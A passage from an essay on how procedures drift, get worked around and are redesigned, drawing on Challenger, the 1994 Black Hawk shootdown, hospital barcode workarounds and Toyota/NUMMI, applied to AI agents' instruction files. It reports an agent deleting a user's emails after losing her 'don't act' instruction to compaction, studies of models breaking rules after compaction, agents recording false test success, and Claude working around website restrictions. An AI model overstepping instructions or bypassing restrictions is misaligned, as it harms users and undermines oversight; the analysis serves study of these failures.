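When erosion recurred, the engineers could compare it with damage they had already accepted instead of with their original expectation that there would be none. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they found that gas had got past a primary ring. They suspected the cold, but the backup had held and they had few other cold launches to compare. That April, a primary ring in another joint failed to seal at all. Managers formally restricted launches but then waived the restriction for each flight because they believed they understood the cause. On 27 January 1986, engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised against launching the next morning, which was forecast to be much colder. They could not prove that cold was the danger, NASA managers challenged them, and the manufacturer's executives withdrew the advice. The next day, Challenger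 broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat as normal what it first saw as a warning. She argues that the people involved were mostly following NASA's rules. The case matters for approval gates because NASA officials held a formal readiness review before every flight and approved the joint each time.

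In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an army officer and organizational scholar, studied a failure in which practice moved away from the written rules while the rules stayed the same. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over the no-fly zone in northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Snook traced several local practices that had developed over the operation's three years.

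| What the plan required | What had become normal | Why it looked reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters search the zone before other aircraft enter | Helicopters often went in first | An exception let them fly to a base just inside the border, and nothing went wrong |
| Aircraft in the zone use its radio frequency | Helicopters stayed on the frequency for flights outside it | Controllers were used to finding them there |
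| Aircraft change their identification code on entering | Helicopters kept the outside code | Their crews apparently did not know of the other code, and nobody corrected them |
| A radar plane controls every flight | Controllers followed helicopters less closely than fighters | Helicopters kept vanishing from radar behind mountains |

These practices caused no trouble while fighters and helicopters rarely met, but that morning they met. The lead fighter pilot's equipment briefly picked up a friendly identification signal, which did not return. Nobody on the radar plane warned the pilots, who mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones and fired. Snook calls the slow separation of local practice from written procedure "practical drift". Planners write rules for days when every unit must coordinate closely. Most days don't require that, so each unit adapts the rules to its own work. When close coordination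 suddenly matters, each unit expects the others to be following the written rules.

Rasmussen, Vaughan and Snook all worked backwards from accidents. People cut similar corners in many places where no accident follows, so we cannot use these accounts to estimate how often drift ends badly. The accounts do show that drift can end badly when hardly anyone has been reckless, and that a long run of successes can be poor evidence of safety.

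### A simulation of sudden complexity

Researchers can study drift without starting from an accident by simulating it, as Brian Pentland, Peng Liu, Waldemar Kremser and Thorvald Hærem did in *The Dynamics of Drift in Digitized Processes* (2020). They drew a process as a network, with a point for each event and a link wherever one event can directly follow another, so a single performance is a path through the network. The simulation then added and removed links a few at a time.

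These small changes can by themselves bring the network to what physicists call self-organized criticality, a state in which one more small change can have an effect of almost any size. In the simulation, further changes could set off a sudden burst of complexity. Benbya et al. (2020), who introduced the study in a journal's special issue, report that the dominant pattern of work after a burst looked very different from the one at the start.

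A single new link between steps can open many new routes through a process. Suppose staff have 20 ways to get from the start to step A and 20 ways to get from step B to the end, but nobody ever goes directly from A to B. The first person to do so opens 20 × 20 = 400 new routes. If there were only one way to reach A and one way to finish from B, the same link would open just one. A reviewer who looks only at the link sees the same small change in both cases.

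The simulation predicts that systems with adaptive programming, which adjust to how people have used them, are prone to such bursts, while systems with deterministic programming are not. An agent that stores lessons from past runs and reads them before the next resembles the adaptive kind. One with a read-only instruction file is closer to the deterministic kind, although the model may still act differently from run to run.

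The simulation shows that adding and removing links is enough to produce bursts, without a crisis, new technology or bad intention. It can't show how often real processes get close to the critical state, and a more complex process isn't necessarily a worse one. The four researchers offer their results as propositions for others to test. Benbya et al. add that researchers may be able to anticipate the range of patterns a complex system could adopt, but not its moment-by-moment path. So a team could take the simulation as a reason to watch an adaptive agent more closely, but not as a forecast of when its procedures will change abruptly.

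### How agents drift: small edits and lost text

An agent's practice can change because small edits accumulate in its stored text, or because text that was guiding it disappears.

Suppose an agent's instruction file contains the line "Ask before deleting any file". The agent keeps interrupting people about temporary files, so it proposes an exception for the folder that holds them. A month later it proposes extending the exception to every folder it created itself. Then it suggests asking only about files that have no saved earlier version, since anyone can restore the others. Finally it proposes "Ask before deleting a file if you are unsure whether it can be restored". Each proposal has a sensible reason and changes only a few words, but together they turn a requirement to ask every time into permission for the agent to judge when asking is necessary. A reviewer who compares each proposal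 only with the last approved version can miss that change, like the engineers who compared new erosion with old.

Files can grow longer in the same way. Chakrabarti measured growth of 2.8% per commit before rewrites. At that rate, a file doubles in about 25 commits, though few reviewers would object to any one addition.

Text can also disappear without anyone editing it. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the surrounding program condenses it into a summary, a step called context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the model doesn't receive whatever the summary leaves out for the rest of the session.

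Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, apparently ran into this in February 2026. For weeks she had used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a small test inbox, where it suggested what to archive or delete. Then she gave it her real inbox and told it not to act until she said so. It began deleting emails, and she could not stop it from her phone. In a Fortune column, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) quotes her as saying that she had to run to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb". Windows Central, in *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, reports her explanation that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction.

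That explanation is Yue's own, and she was not sure of all of it. She had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed something. Reports also differ on the damage. Windows Central describes hundreds of deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent tried to delete them.

The case fits the definition of drift imperfectly, because the change came all at once and Yue's instruction, which she had typed into the chat, was never a standing procedure. But it has something in common with the shootdown in Iraq. Weeks of success had made Yue confident in an arrangement that may have worked only because the test inbox was small. Afterwards the agent told her it had saved a hard rule to its memory that it must show its plan and get approval before acting. This was a sensible standing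 procedure, but the agent had written it before Yue could approve the wording.

Experiments give firmer evidence that compaction can cause such failures. *Governance Decay* (Shiyang Chen, 2026) tested seven models in 1,323 episodes. The models never broke a rule while it was in view, but after compaction they broke it in 30% of cases overall, and in up to 59%. Violations stayed at zero when the summary kept the rule and rose to 38% when it dropped the rule, which suggests that the missing text caused them. The effect was 8.3 times larger for an organization's own policies than for hard safety norms, probably because models learn general norms in training but know an organization's policies only from the text in front of them.

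A team that tracks only whether its agent finishes tasks could easily miss this. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compacting earlier barely changed task scores for models that can read about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. But on one of its benchmarks, agents lost more rules as compactions accumulated. In records of real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

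The remedies keep rules from being summarized. Chen's method carries the rule forward word for word, which adds about 47 tokens. It brought violations back to zero in the main test, though Chen also reports cases in which it fails. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) proposes a program that picks out such constraints and stores them separately. In its opening example, which closely resembles Yue's case, an agent obeys "Don't act until I tell you to" before compaction, then deletes 10 emails without approval afterward. Moving a lasting rule from the chat to the instruction file should also help in products that reread that file after compaction, such as Claude Code.

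### Comparing the sum of changes with a baseline

Reviewing each edit on its own limits the size of individual changes but not their cumulative effect. If reviewers approve any change of size *e* or less, *n* approved edits can move a procedure as far as *n* × *e* from the original. Reviewers also miss text that is lost without anyone submitting an edit. One remedy is to keep a dated copy of the procedure and a record of how the agent behaved under it, and to compare the current text and behaviour with that baseline periodically.

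Pentland, Vaast and Wolf, in *Theorizing Process Dynamics with Directed Graphs*, show how such a comparison can work on behaviour. They took two years of computer records from four dermatology clinics, covering more than 57,000 patient visits. For each clinic and day, they counted how often each of 300 kinds of event occurred and how often one directly followed another. They measured the similarity between sets of counts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. They compared every day with one fixed reference day, and each five-day period with the five days before it.

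Comparing each day only with the day before can hide slow change. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers treated as arrows. Suppose a clinic's arrow turned by one degree a day, always in the same direction. Each day would score 0.9998 against the day before, which looks perfectly stable. Against a fixed reference taken at the start, the score would fall to 0.87 after 30 days, 0.5 after 60 and 0 after 90.

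The changes in the real clinics were abrupt, so both comparisons showed them. They occurred in all four clinics on the same dates, but the medical staff had not noticed them. Pentland and colleagues eventually traced one change to a new privacy control on psychiatric records and the others to the start and end of flu season, when staff asked every patient about vaccination. None was a fault or a burst of the kind in the simulation. The researchers could date the changes from the records, but they had to talk to staff to learn the causes.

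One could argue that periodic comparison is enough, and a team could let its agent edit freely and review the total change once a month. Reviewers would see the whole change to the deletion rule at once instead of four harmless-looking pieces, and they would not have to read every correction of a renamed command. If they compared behaviour as well as text, they might also catch rules that compaction keeps removing.

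But a monthly comparison would catch some harm too late. Yue's agent was deleting emails faster than she could reach her computer, and they would have been gone before the comparison was made. Comparison also works poorly for rules about rare events. If an agent has lost its rule for data breaches, its behaviour in a month without a breach will still match the baseline. And comparing only the text would have missed what happened in Iraq, where the written plan stayed in force while the units stopped following it. Comparison with a baseline can catch what a review of single edits misses, but it does not replace that review where one bad edit could do lasting damage.

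A team must also decide when to replace the baseline. If it adopts the current version after every review, it will see only the changes since the last one, and the procedure can keep drifting more slowly, as NASA's idea of acceptable damage did. If it never replaces the baseline, the differences will eventually include years of approved improvements, and reviewers may stop reading them. Keeping both the original and the latest approved version avoids both problems. Reviewers can compare the current procedure with the latest approved version to find what is new, and with the original to judge whether they would have approved the whole change if the agent had proposed it all at once.

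## Workarounds: local fixes that leave the procedure unrepaired

People rarely notice drift while it is happening, but someone who works around a procedure usually knows they are doing so. A workaround gets past an obstacle in one case but leaves the procedure unchanged, so whoever follows it next meets the same obstacle.

Most research on workarounds comes from hospitals. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013), in *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, reviewed 58 studies and found that fewer than 30% defined the term. Their own definition covers behaviour that may differ from what the organization prescribes or intends, and that gets round a real or perceived hindrance to reach a goal "or to achieve it more readily". It therefore includes shortcuts that weren't needed to reach the goal.

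### Exceptions, emergencies and shortcuts

Many hospitals have nurses scan the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the drug's package before giving a drug. A computer warns the nurse if either doesn't match the prescription.

Whether skipping the wristband scan is a workaround depends on the local rules. In *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2017) set out the rules at four Dutch hospitals before observing nurses there. At three of them, nurses could select a patient by hand if the patient had no barcode, so doing that followed the procedure. The fourth hospital's instructions didn't cover the case. At one hospital, if a patient was asleep, nurses left the drug at the bedside, recorded it as given and checked at 2 a.m. Yet *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration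 Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008), a study of five American hospitals, lists recording a dose before the patient has taken it among the workarounds. An exception the organization has authorized is part of the procedure, but it may still be unsafe.

In an emergency, a nurse might skip the scan and give a drug at once. This is an exception if the hospital's rules allow it and a workaround if they don't, even if every colleague would have done the same. Calling it a workaround doesn't blame the nurse, but the case is worth recording because it shows that the rule needs an emergency clause.

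It is harder to tell whether a shortcut taken for convenience is a workaround. Van der Veen (2018), in *Information technology and medication safety*, describes a workaround as a way to do a task when something blocks the usual method or it isn't working well, and a method that is merely slow can count as not working well. One practical test is whether the person can name something that somebody could repair. A nurse who has to walk back to the supply room for each patient's drugs can name that walk as the problem, whereas one who skips the scan because nothing has ever gone wrong has no problem to name and has just not followed the procedure.

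### Why capable nurses did not report problems

Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, observed 26 nurses for 239 hours at nine hospitals, eight of which they chose for their reputation for excellent nursing. They saw 194 failures, of which 28 were errors, such as forgetting a patient's drugs for a whole shift. The other 166 were problems, in which something the nurse needed was missing or something was in the way. Typical problems were missing medication and ordinary meals delivered to diabetic patients.

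A first-order fix gets past an obstacle once, while a second-order fix also addresses the cause so that the obstacle does not recur. One night nurse who ran out of clean linen made a first-order fix by taking some from another unit. Another nurse made a second-order fix when she received a sleeping two-year-old on a specialized intensive-care bed that should not have been moved. She sent the bed back and phoned the intensive-care manager, so that the manager could talk to the colleague who had made the mistake.

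Phone calls like hers were rare. The nurses responded to 93% of the problems with only a first-order fix, even though Tucker and Edmondson counted any behaviour that drew attention to a problem as second-order.

The nurses were experienced and conscientious. All had worked on their unit for more than three years, and nine in ten of those observed for an entire shift stayed late without pay, for 45 minutes on average. The problems weren't technically difficult. Tucker and Edmondson attributed the nurses' silence to things that hospitals value. Hospitals teach nurses to take personal responsibility for problems, so each nurse solved them alone. Units ran with so little slack that nobody had time to look for causes. Hospitals had also taken managers out of the daily work in the name of empowerment, so nobody nearby had the authority to resolve problems with other departments. This was a serious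 gap because 91% of the problems came from a breakdown in getting information or materials to the nurse.

Nurses also had social reasons not to report problems. Seventy percent of those interviewed believed that their manager expected them to cope with daily disruptions on their own, and asking for help could look like incompetence. When they needed help, they tended to ask people they were close to rather than those best placed to correct the problem. Nurses had a reason to cope alone as well, since seven of nine said they felt gratified when they found a way past an obstacle.

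Each fix also removed the evidence someone would have needed to address the cause. The night nurse didn't report the shortage to whoever stocked the linen. She brought back several sets from the other unit for her colleagues, which left that unit short and gave her colleagues no reason to complain. A manager who heard no complaints could easily conclude that supplies were adequate. The nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to failures of this kind, which left them even less time to pursue causes.

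A third of the observation hours came from one small hospital, so the 93% describes these nurses and is not an estimate for hospitals in general. Still, the pattern varied strikingly little among hospitals chosen for excellence.

### How often nurses work around barcode scanning

Koppel and colleagues watched and interviewed staff between 2003 and 2006, and identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. In seven of the types, staff left out a step, such as scanning the drug. In one they did the steps in the wrong order, and in the other seven they changed or added a step. Some nurses fixed copies of patients' barcodes to doorjambs or carts, or wore them on their belts, and scanned those instead of the wristband. The probable causes included smudged labels, chewed wristbands, failing batteries and too few staff. Some computer carts did not fit into patients' rooms, so nurses left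 the cart in the hallway and took only the scanner in. They could then miss a warning on the cart that they had the wrong patient.

In one month of computer records from four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the drugs they gave. In a Dutch study, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020), observers watched 272 nurses give 5,793 doses and saw at least one workaround in 62.7% of cases.

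The two figures measure different things. The American figure counts overrides that the computer recorded, so it misses workarounds such as scanning a copied barcode on a doorjamb, which the computer records as an ordinary scan. The Dutch observers checked nurses' actions against the ward's written procedures. Under the study plan, any deviation counted, even forgetting a patient, so the total probably includes mistakes and needless shortcuts as well as workarounds in the narrower sense.

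Workload was the strongest predictor of workarounds. On shifts with five or fewer patients per nurse, 45% of administrations involved a workaround, compared with 85% on shifts with six or more. Adjusted for time of day, drug type and other factors, the odds of a workaround (the chance of one divided by the chance of none) were 5.6 times as high on the busier shifts. Nurses with more than two years' experience were about as likely as newer nurses to use workarounds.

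The Dutch team had already used the same observations to estimate the link between workarounds and medication errors. In *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018) found that the odds of an error were 3.06 times as high when the nurse used a workaround (95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). For example, if errors occurred in 10% of administrations without a workaround, they would occur in about 25% of those with one. In 78% of the errors, the patient never received the dose.

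There are several reasons to doubt that workarounds caused the whole difference:

- A nurse with too many patients is more likely both to skip a scan and to miss a dose. The 2017 plan listed adjustments for the ward, day, time of round and number of drugs, but not for the number of patients per nurse. If the published analysis followed the plan, part of the effect of a heavy workload is still in the estimate.
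- A patient who is out of the room can be the reason for a missing scan and for a missed dose.
- The plan's definitions overlap. It lists a nurse forgetting a patient as an example of a workaround, and an omitted dose is also an error.

Skipping a safeguard probably still does some harm. Eze, Marufu and colleagues (2025) compared ways to reduce medication errors in a meta-analysis, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*. They found that technologies built into the workflow reduced errors most, though this group included dose calculators and infusion pumps as well as barcodes. They also rated the 2020 Dutch study low on quality. Workarounds and errors clearly occur together, but a hospital that banned workarounds without hiring more nurses might prevent far fewer errors than one would expect from the figure of 3.06.

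### Coding agents also leave the cause in place

One might expect agents to report obstacles more readily than nurses do, because an agent doesn't need to protect its reputation or get to the next patient, and adding a sentence to its final reply takes almost no time. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, tested how agents respond to three outdated lines from the instruction files of real projects. Each line had been correct until somebody moved the code it referred to, and had survived between 2 and 13 later edits of its file.

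The researchers planted bugs in the projects' code to create 22 repair tasks. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted every task several times with the outdated line, with a corrected line and with the line removed, for 732 runs in total.

| Outdated line | Runs that used the old path | Extra effort compared with the corrected line |
|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | About two tool calls per run for Sonnet; none detected for Haiku |
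| Location of a code file (cog) | 0 of 84 | None detected |
| Steps for adding a component (aghub) | 55 of 80 | None detected overall |

Sonnet needed 7.8 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or reading a file) with the outdated test command and 5.8 with the corrected one, though Mehtiyev and colleagues treat this difference as exploratory. The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run with either version of the line, so a team that looked only at results would not have known that anything was wrong. No task required the file named in the cog line, which probably explains why no agent looked for it.

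The outdated command also led to false reports of success, which matter more than the extra calls. The command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests. But the agents had piped its output through a small program that shortens long text, and the system reported success because that program worked. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of the repair tested nothing. As with the copied barcode on the doorjamb, the record showed a check that had not taken place. Sonnet went on to run real tests in all 40 runs, but a less persistent agent could have stopped after the first check.

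Across the three projects, agents used an old path in 133 runs. They found the right one in 130 of these, usually within a few calls, and told the user about the outdated line in 21. They never suggested correcting it, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. By Tucker and Edmondson's lenient standard, the 21 reports count as second-order responses, a rate of 16% compared with 7% for the nurses, though the settings are too different for the comparison to mean much. None of the runs met the stricter standard of repairing the cause or proposing a repair.

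Nobody had asked the agents to maintain the file or forbidden them to. The prompt contained only the bug report, and the agents could run commands without asking for permission. The experiment therefore shows only the default behavior of two models from one company. In 22 of its 120 runs on aghub, Haiku pointed out other outdated parts of the file, often explaining that it had left them alone because they weren't part of the bug. That is defensible, since someone who asks for a bug fix may not want other files changed, but an agent can still propose a correction without editing the file.

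Whether Sonnet reported the outdated test command seems to have depended on when it ran into the problem. In one set of 20 runs, it usually did so while checking its own repair, and it mentioned the missing folder in 17 of them. In another 20, it ran into the problem earlier, while reproducing the bug, and never mentioned the folder. It probably reported what was relevant to the result and left out what it had already got past.

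### Violation, or information about a bad procedure

Debono and colleagues found that researchers tend to have polarized views of workarounds. Some treat them as violations, while others see them as signs of local resilience and opportunities for improvement.

The reason to treat a workaround as a violation is that the person using it may not see what the skipped step protects against. A nurse who scans a copied barcode finishes sooner and usually has the right patient anyway. But the scan can no longer catch a wrong patient, because the copy matches no matter who is in the bed. A long run of harmless days doesn't mean the step was unnecessary, as the history of the Challenger joint shows.

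One reason to treat a workaround as information is that most of the causes Koppel and colleagues list are faults that somebody other than the nurse could repair. In the Dutch hospitals, staffing mattered much more than experience. One hospital system replaced the batteries in all its machines after repeated failures, and the makers of the scanning systems changed some hardware and software in response to the researchers' findings. Punishing workarounds would make such information harder to get, because nurses who already kept quiet about missing linen would have another reason to do so.

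Both readings can be true of the same act. Copying wristbands is dangerous, and it is also evidence that the originals don't scan. If a hospital only confiscates the copies, staff will probably find another workaround. Ordering better wristbands addresses the cause, but patients remain at risk until the new ones arrive if the copies stay in use.

How an agent first interprets an obstacle should depend on what kind it is. A missing folder is a fault that nobody meant to stop the work, while a denied permission is usually someone's decision. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that when Claude took unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, it had mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent that meets a restriction should stop and report it, even if it can see a way past. A restriction that keeps blocking legitimate work may be too broad, but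 a person can learn that from a record of the blocked attempts, so the agent doesn't need to bypass it.

### What an agent should log

The barcode systems in Koppel's study required nurses to give a reason for every override. The resulting log was useful, but for about three-quarters of the drug overrides the reason amounted to "it won't scan", which left unclear whether the label or the scanner was at fault. A manager could count these entries but couldn't tell from them whether to print better labels or buy new scanners.

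So an agent's log needs separate fields that lead to a repair. An entry for the outdated test command in pyflow might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The line, and the file it is in | `pytest tests/ifds`, in AGENTS.md |
| What happened | Folder not found; no tests ran |
| Fault or restriction | Fault: the tests moved to `tests/analysis/ifds` on July 14, 2026 |
| What the agent did instead | Ran the tests in the new folder |
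| Whether the step still served its purpose | Yes: the tests ran and passed |
| Suggested correction | Change the path in the line |

The first field matters because agents rarely state the source of their actions. The agent mentioned the instruction file before using the old path in only 2 of the 133 runs, so someone reading the other transcripts could not have traced the mistake to that file. The fifth field shows whether a workaround was harmless or bypassed a safeguard. If the agent had skipped the tests instead of finding them, the entry would need attention the first time it appeared.

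An agent cannot log an obstacle it hasn't noticed, so the surrounding program should record some obstacles itself. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that the program flag nonexistent paths in the instruction file and that agents treat a test run with no tests as a failure. They did not evaluate either measure.

The log also shows when the same obstacle keeps recurring. Unlike a nurse who remembers her earlier trips to fetch linen, an agent that starts each session afresh may meet the same obstacle fifty times and treat it as new each time. Once the log shows a pattern, the agent could save the new command to its memory and use it from then on. For a moved test folder, this habit would do little harm.

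But the habit would also remove the error that might have led somebody to correct the line, much as the spare linen did, and no one would have judged whether the departure was safe. If the agent keeps skipping a slow set of tests because they time out, and saves that as a lesson, the project loses a check that no one decided to drop. A proposal gives the same evidence to someone who may know why the tests are there and can choose between a longer time limit and a faster test. In the meantime, the agent can keep using the workaround if the obstacle is a fault, the workaround still does what the step was for, and the agent logs each use.

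The number of repetitions that should trigger a proposal depends partly on how much harm a wrong change would do. The proposal should normally correct the line rather than delete it. When Mehtiyev and colleagues removed the outdated aghub steps, agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs. With no test command in the pyflow file, Sonnet needed as many tool calls as it had with the outdated command.

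A busy project could generate too many reports to handle, since forty sessions could file forty entries about one renamed folder. If a program groups entries by the line they concern, the maintainer gets one proposal with a count of forty, but somebody still has to answer it. One of the nurses in Tucker and Edmondson's study recalled that colleagues used to suggest changes, but "no one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying". Unlike those nurses, an agent may keep filing proposals even if nobody reads them, and the outdated line will stay in the file.

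## Deliberate redesign: when a procedure should be revised

Reporting an outdated line in a procedure helps only if somebody acts on the report. Deliberate redesign means changing a procedure on purpose, for stated reasons. Some of the best evidence on it comes from car plants, because workers repeat a job hundreds of times a day and can time it before and after a change.

### A car plant where workers wrote the procedures

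When General Motors closed its assembly plant in Fremont, California, in 1982, absenteeism was about 25% and more than 700 grievances were unresolved. The plant reopened in 1984 as New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI), a joint venture in which Toyota ran production. About 85% of the new workers had worked at the old plant, and the same union represented them. According to *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992), the plant was the most productive car assembly plant in the United States within two years. Absenteeism averaged 2.5% over NUMMI's first four years.

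The old plant had employed 82 industrial engineers. Joel Smith, a union official, told Adler how job design worked in most American car plants. An engineer calculated a method from a manual of standard movements. The foreman accepted the method but then redesigned it, and the worker did the job a third way, except perhaps when the boss walked by. Since the written method wasn't the one in use, nobody could improve it.

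Workers at NUMMI had a large say in designing their work methods but very little freedom to depart from them on a given day. The plant had no industrial engineers to define methods. Instead, team members learned to analyse a job and timed one another with stopwatches, working at a pace they could sustain. They took the best performance, split it into small parts and looked for a better way to do each one. The team leader compared the result with the best from the other shift, and everyone then had to follow the agreed method, down to the second, until the teams changed it. A team could not change it alone, because both shifts had to use the same method, the teams before and after them on the line had to accept it, and the plant had a detailed procedure for proposing changes.

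At Takaoka, the Japanese plant on which Toyota modelled NUMMI, team leaders spent 15 to 30 minutes every Monday examining every job. NUMMI's teams repeated the analysis only when a problem occurred or the line speed changed. A manager told Adler that the plant could adapt to a new line speed in four to six weeks, compared with six months to a year at a traditional plant.

A new car model changes many jobs at once. Much organization theory holds that a plant must choose between more efficiency and more flexibility, so Adler, Goldoftas and Levine (1999), in *Flexibility Versus Efficiency?*, studied how the NUMMI car plant handled these changes. They credited its success partly to meta-routines, or procedures for changing other procedures, and partly to having workers switch between ordinary production and redesign instead of doing both at once. But in a separate article, the same researchers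 report that safety regulators cited NUMMI in 1993 for paying too little attention to ergonomics when it introduced a new model.

Some workers also had reasons to keep improvements to themselves. One told Adler that he would never report a few spare seconds, because management would fill them with more work. Another complained that young workers on the night shift set a pace that older ones couldn't match. A third said that the written job often left out tasks such as fetching parts or replacing a broken tool. Over 70% of workers made at least one suggestion each year, and management had promised not to lay anyone off as a result, but that promise didn't cover how hard they would have to work.

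NUMMI is good evidence that a workforce can follow strict procedures and revise them often. It is weaker evidence that workers became more productive because they wrote their own procedures, since training, job security and union relations changed at the same time. Adler treats the plant's job design as one explanation among several.

### Changes as experiments

*Decoding the DNA of the Toyota Production System* (Spear and Bowen, 1999) draws on a four-year study of more than 40 plants, some of which used Toyota's system. It concludes that Toyota treats each procedure as a prediction. At its plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, a worker installs the right front seat of a Camry in seven tasks and 55 seconds. Marks on the floor divide the work area into tenths, so a worker who is still on the fourth task at the sixth mark can see that he is late.

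The written procedure for installing a seat rests on two predictions, that the worker can follow it and that following it produces a properly installed seat. If the worker can't follow the steps, the supervisor finds out why and either retrains him or changes the job. If he follows them and the seat is still defective, retraining won't help and the job needs redesigning. Anyone who wants to revise a procedure after a failure therefore needs to know whether the person or agent followed it.

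Changing a procedure involves predicting what the change will do. At one factory, switching a machine from one part to another took 15 minutes. A group set out to cut that to five and got it down to seven and a half. Hajime Ohba, who ran Toyota's support centre for suppliers, asked why they hadn't reached five. They cited the machine's complexity and the cost of upgrades. Ohba asked whether they needed four bolts or whether two would do. He also wanted them to see that five minutes had been a wish, because they had never worked out how much time each change should save. When they fell short, they couldn't tell which of their assumptions was wrong.

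Spear and Bowen report that people at Toyota make changes at the lowest possible level of the organization, guided by a teacher, usually their supervisor. With this kind of guidance, assembly workers at a mattress factory owned by the Toyota supplier Aisin Seiki learned to test ideas and redesigned how they attached the edging tape, which cut defects by 90%. But the plant manager led the change from three production lines to two, because he was responsible for how work flowed between them. The lowest possible level is therefore the lowest one responsible for everyone the change affects.

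Toyota calls its tools "countermeasures" rather than solutions, because it expects to replace them when conditions change or somebody finds a better way. For example, a factory might hold extra stock because a machine breaks down unpredictably. Toyota keeps this stock separate from stock held for other reasons, and whoever is responsible for the machine tries to make it unnecessary. The procedure therefore has a reason and an owner from the start, which the unexplained rules in many instruction files lack.

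The system also depends on people reporting trouble at once. One NUMMI manager estimated that workers on the final assembly line pulled a cord about 100 times a day to signal a problem. A team leader there complained that supervisors had begun restarting the line without asking what was wrong, though Adler's later interviews suggest this was temporary.

The whole account calls for some caution. These rules are Spear and Bowen's reconstruction, since Toyota never wrote them down and its workers often can't state them. One of the two had also spent five months on a Toyota team that taught the system to a supplier. They note that few manufacturers have managed to copy the system.

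### Rules that help and rules that only constrain

*Two Types of Bureaucracy* (Adler and Borys, 1996) describes a company with certified quality procedures where engineers wrote the instructions and workers had to sign them as if they were contracts. The instructions gave no reasons. Managers said the signatures left an audit trail, but workers thought the signatures were meant to protect the managers, and they secretly worked around the procedures.

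Adler and Borys call such rules coercive, meaning that managers design them to extract effort and compliance. Enabling rules help people do their jobs. They record what others have learned, explain their purpose, and let users see how the work is going and fix problems. A product development manual might include the best example so far of each document as well as the blank form. In one organization, design teams competed to get their documents into the next edition.

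The two kinds can look alike on paper. NUMMI prescribed movements in more detail than the old plant had, but its workers had helped write the prescriptions and could get them changed. Under a coercive rule, managers treat any departure as suspect, whereas at NUMMI a departure meant either the worker needed training or the method needed revising.

The distinction affects how anyone deciding whether to revise a rule should read a complaint about it. A rule meant to help its user is failing if the user keeps struggling with it, but a rule meant to stop the user will cause some struggling even when it works. For example, a rule that an agent must ask before deleting files works by interrupting the agent. Adler and Borys were mainly explaining why employees resent some rules and welcome others. An agent's resentment isn't the issue here, but the features they list, especially a stated purpose,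 also help people judge whether a rule still works.

### When new text leaves practice unchanged

Toyota uses experiments to check what people do after a change, but many organizations only issue a new document. Pentland and Feldman (2008), in *Designing routines*, use a failed software project to argue that designing an artifact, such as a form or a program, differs from designing a routine. People may use the new artifact in unexpected ways or not at all.

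A surgical checklist is a short list the operating team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. In an early study at eight hospitals around the world, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after the checklist was introduced, and complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Ontario, Canada, then required its hospitals to report publicly on checklist use. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues published a comparison of the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 of those hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, although the hospitals reported using the checklist almost every time.

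This is what one would expect if staff ticked the boxes and carried on as before. Lucian Leape, a specialist in patient safety, argued in an accompanying editorial that the most likely explanation was that the teams had not really used the checklist. But Urbach and colleagues measured deaths and complications and did not observe the teams at work. Practice may have changed but made little difference to patients. Three months may also be too short for a team to learn a new way of working. The result for deaths was compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase, so it doesn't exclude a worthwhile benefit. The study fits Pentland and Feldman's claim but can't confirm it, as observers in the operating rooms could have.

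D'Adderio (2011), in *Artifacts at the centre of routines*, objects both to the view that written procedures determine what people do and to the view that they hardly matter. She notes that a procedure becomes more durable when an organization builds it into software or machines. The gap between text and practice is probably narrower for agents than for surgeons, given how closely the agents in Xu and Wu's experiment followed outdated files. But Chakrabarti's test on real tasks showed that the gap doesn't disappear, so a team that has rewritten an instruction file still has to check what the agent does afterward.

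### Copying a working procedure before changing it

A revision that changes practice can still do harm if it comes too early. In a 2012 study of a large franchise organization, Sidney Winter, Gabriel Szulanski and colleagues found that units that departed early from the company's proven way of working were more likely to fail than those that copied it accurately. Winter and Szulanski's explanation is that a working template contains details whose contribution nobody fully understands. A newcomer who changes several of them at the start can't tell which ones mattered, and if sales are poor, they no longer have a working original to compare with.

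The finding has limits. A franchise owner may try something different because the shop is already in trouble, in which case the trouble caused the change. The finding may also apply less to instruction files, because most of them haven't been proven at many similar sites the way a franchise template has.

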